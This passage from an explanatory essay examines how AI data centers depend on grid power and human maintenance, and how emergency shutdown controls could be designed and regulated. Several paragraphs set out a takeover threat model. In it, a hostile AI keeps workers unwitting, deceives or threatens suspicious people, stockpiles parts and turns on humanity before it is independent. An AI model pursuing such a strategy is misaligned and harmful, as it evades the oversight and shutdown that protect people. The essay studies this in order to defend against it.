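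The public grid would not run for long without people either. Control room staff balance supply and demand, and crews repair broken lines. Nuclear reactors can run for 18 to 24 months between refuelings but need operators, and most gas plants store little fuel on site. A single unrepaired fault might not matter, but storms and equipment failures would keep causing more. Spare parts would also run short, since even well-staffed companies now wait a long time for transformers and generators.

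### Would a hostile AI system still need people?

This dependence on maintenance gives an AI system acting against people a reason not to harm the workers who keep it running. Besides data center technicians, it would need the factories that make its chips and transformers, the workers who supply its fuel, and the food, transport and infrastructure that all of them depend on. If it disrupted these, it could leave itself unable to keep running.

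But an AI system that needs people's labor may not need their informed consent. Technicians can replace a server without knowing what it computes. A system that controlled money or company accounts could order repairs from ordinary contractors, and it could deceive or threaten people who became suspicious. Dependence on human labor would therefore protect better against a sudden attack on humanity than against a gradual loss of control.

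People could exploit a data center's dependence on human maintenance by refusing to do repairs. This would work only if enough of them recognized the danger and coordinated, and the site might run for weeks before it failed. Opening the breakers would be much faster, so refusing repairs is more useful for keeping a site shut down than for stopping it in an emergency.

Robots weaken the labor argument gradually. If robots can do a fraction *r* of the physical repairs at a site, the average time between repairs that need a person becomes 1/(1 − *r*) times as long. For example, a site that needs one repair a day would need a person about every ten days if robots did 90% of the repairs, and about every 100 days if they did 99%.

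The last few percent of maintenance work would probably be the hardest to automate. Replacing a standard server is a repetitive task in a tidy building, while repairing a burst pipe or a transformer means handling unfamiliar damage. Robots also break and need parts, so a system would have to automate much of manufacturing, as well as data center maintenance, before it could do without people permanently. But a stockpile of spare parts could let it go years without manufacturing new ones, so it could turn against people before it was fully independent of them.

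Robots could affect shutdown much earlier than this by letting companies run data centers with few or no staff on site. There might then be nobody there to open a breaker if remote controls failed.

### Surviving faults while obeying a shutdown order

Equipment that protects a data center against accidents can obstruct a deliberate shutdown, as backup power did in Strasbourg. Generators that start whenever grid power is lost will start even if someone cut the power on purpose, because they cannot distinguish a shutdown order from a fault. Designers can avoid this problem by sending shutdown orders through a channel separate from the sensors that detect faults.

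The Texas rule already distinguishes between the two. A site must ride through ordinary frequency disturbances, but it may disconnect as part of its utility's load-shedding program or if it has sold the grid a service that requires it to reduce demand. ERCOT can also order a site off the grid if it has failed to ride through a fault and poses an imminent risk. The site must then stay off the grid until its owner shows that it can comply with the rule, though it could keep running on its own generators.

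Contracts for flexible demand offer another model. A company agrees to use less power when supply is short, usually in return for payment, cheaper power or a faster grid connection. When the grid operator sends a signal, software at the data center slows the chips or pauses less urgent jobs. In a 2025 test in Phoenix, Emerald AI used such software to cut the power draw of a 256-chip cluster by 25% for three hours. The site can still ride through a voltage dip, because the software responds to the operator's signal, not to the voltage.

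An emergency shutdown would require additional controls to turn off all the chips, keep the generators from starting and disconnect the batteries, while leaving the cooling pumps on until the chips had cooled. The equipment would then have to stay off until an authorized person reset it. Otherwise, the recovery software or the next shift could restart the run.

Regular use of flexible demand could test this system's communications and software, but not the shutdown of backup power. At 15 curtailments a year, a site would take about two years to reach the 29 consecutive successes needed for confidence that the success rate was above 90%. Donnellan and colleagues warn that frequent demand response may add to the risks at sites with their own power plants.

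A shutdown control need not cause many accidental outages, either. Industrial safety systems often use three separate channels and act when any two agree. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of wrongly signaling a shutdown during a grid fault, and a 1% chance of failing to pass on a real order. If the channels fail independently, the chances are as follows:

| When the site shuts down | Accidental shutdown during a fault | Failure to obey an order |
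|---|---|---|
| A single channel signals | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two channels signals | 2% | 0.01% |
| Both of two channels signal | 0.01% | 2% |
| Any two of three channels signal | 0.03% | 0.03% |

A designer with two channels has to choose which kind of error to reduce. Three channels make both kinds much rarer than a single channel does, because two must fail together to cause an error. If *p* is the chance that one channel fails, the chance that at least two of the three fail is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. The benefit depends on the channels failing independently, so they should not share a program and sensors, as the two generator controllers did in Google's London outage.

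New grid rules could support such a system. NERC's August draft would require operators of large computing sites to keep a working communication line to grid operators, detect when it fails and train staff to follow spoken instructions. An agency responsible for AI emergencies could use a similar arrangement, but it would need its own legal authority. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that other grid operators included measures for flexible demand in their November proposals.

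Mandatory curtailment faces legal obstacles. In October, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan, including a provision to curtail large customers that had not brought matching new generation. FERC said the provision intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM had hoped to curtail new large customers from 2027, but the decision makes it uncertain whether it can. State laws and voluntary contracts may be easier routes.

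A future rule could also unintentionally slow an emergency shutdown. According to Egan and Choi's timeline, PJM will develop limits in early 2027 on how quickly large computing sites may change their demand. If the limit were 100 MW per minute, a 1.2 GW campus would need 12 minutes to shut down. PJM could avoid this by exempting emergency shutdowns and requiring operators to warn it first whenever they have time.
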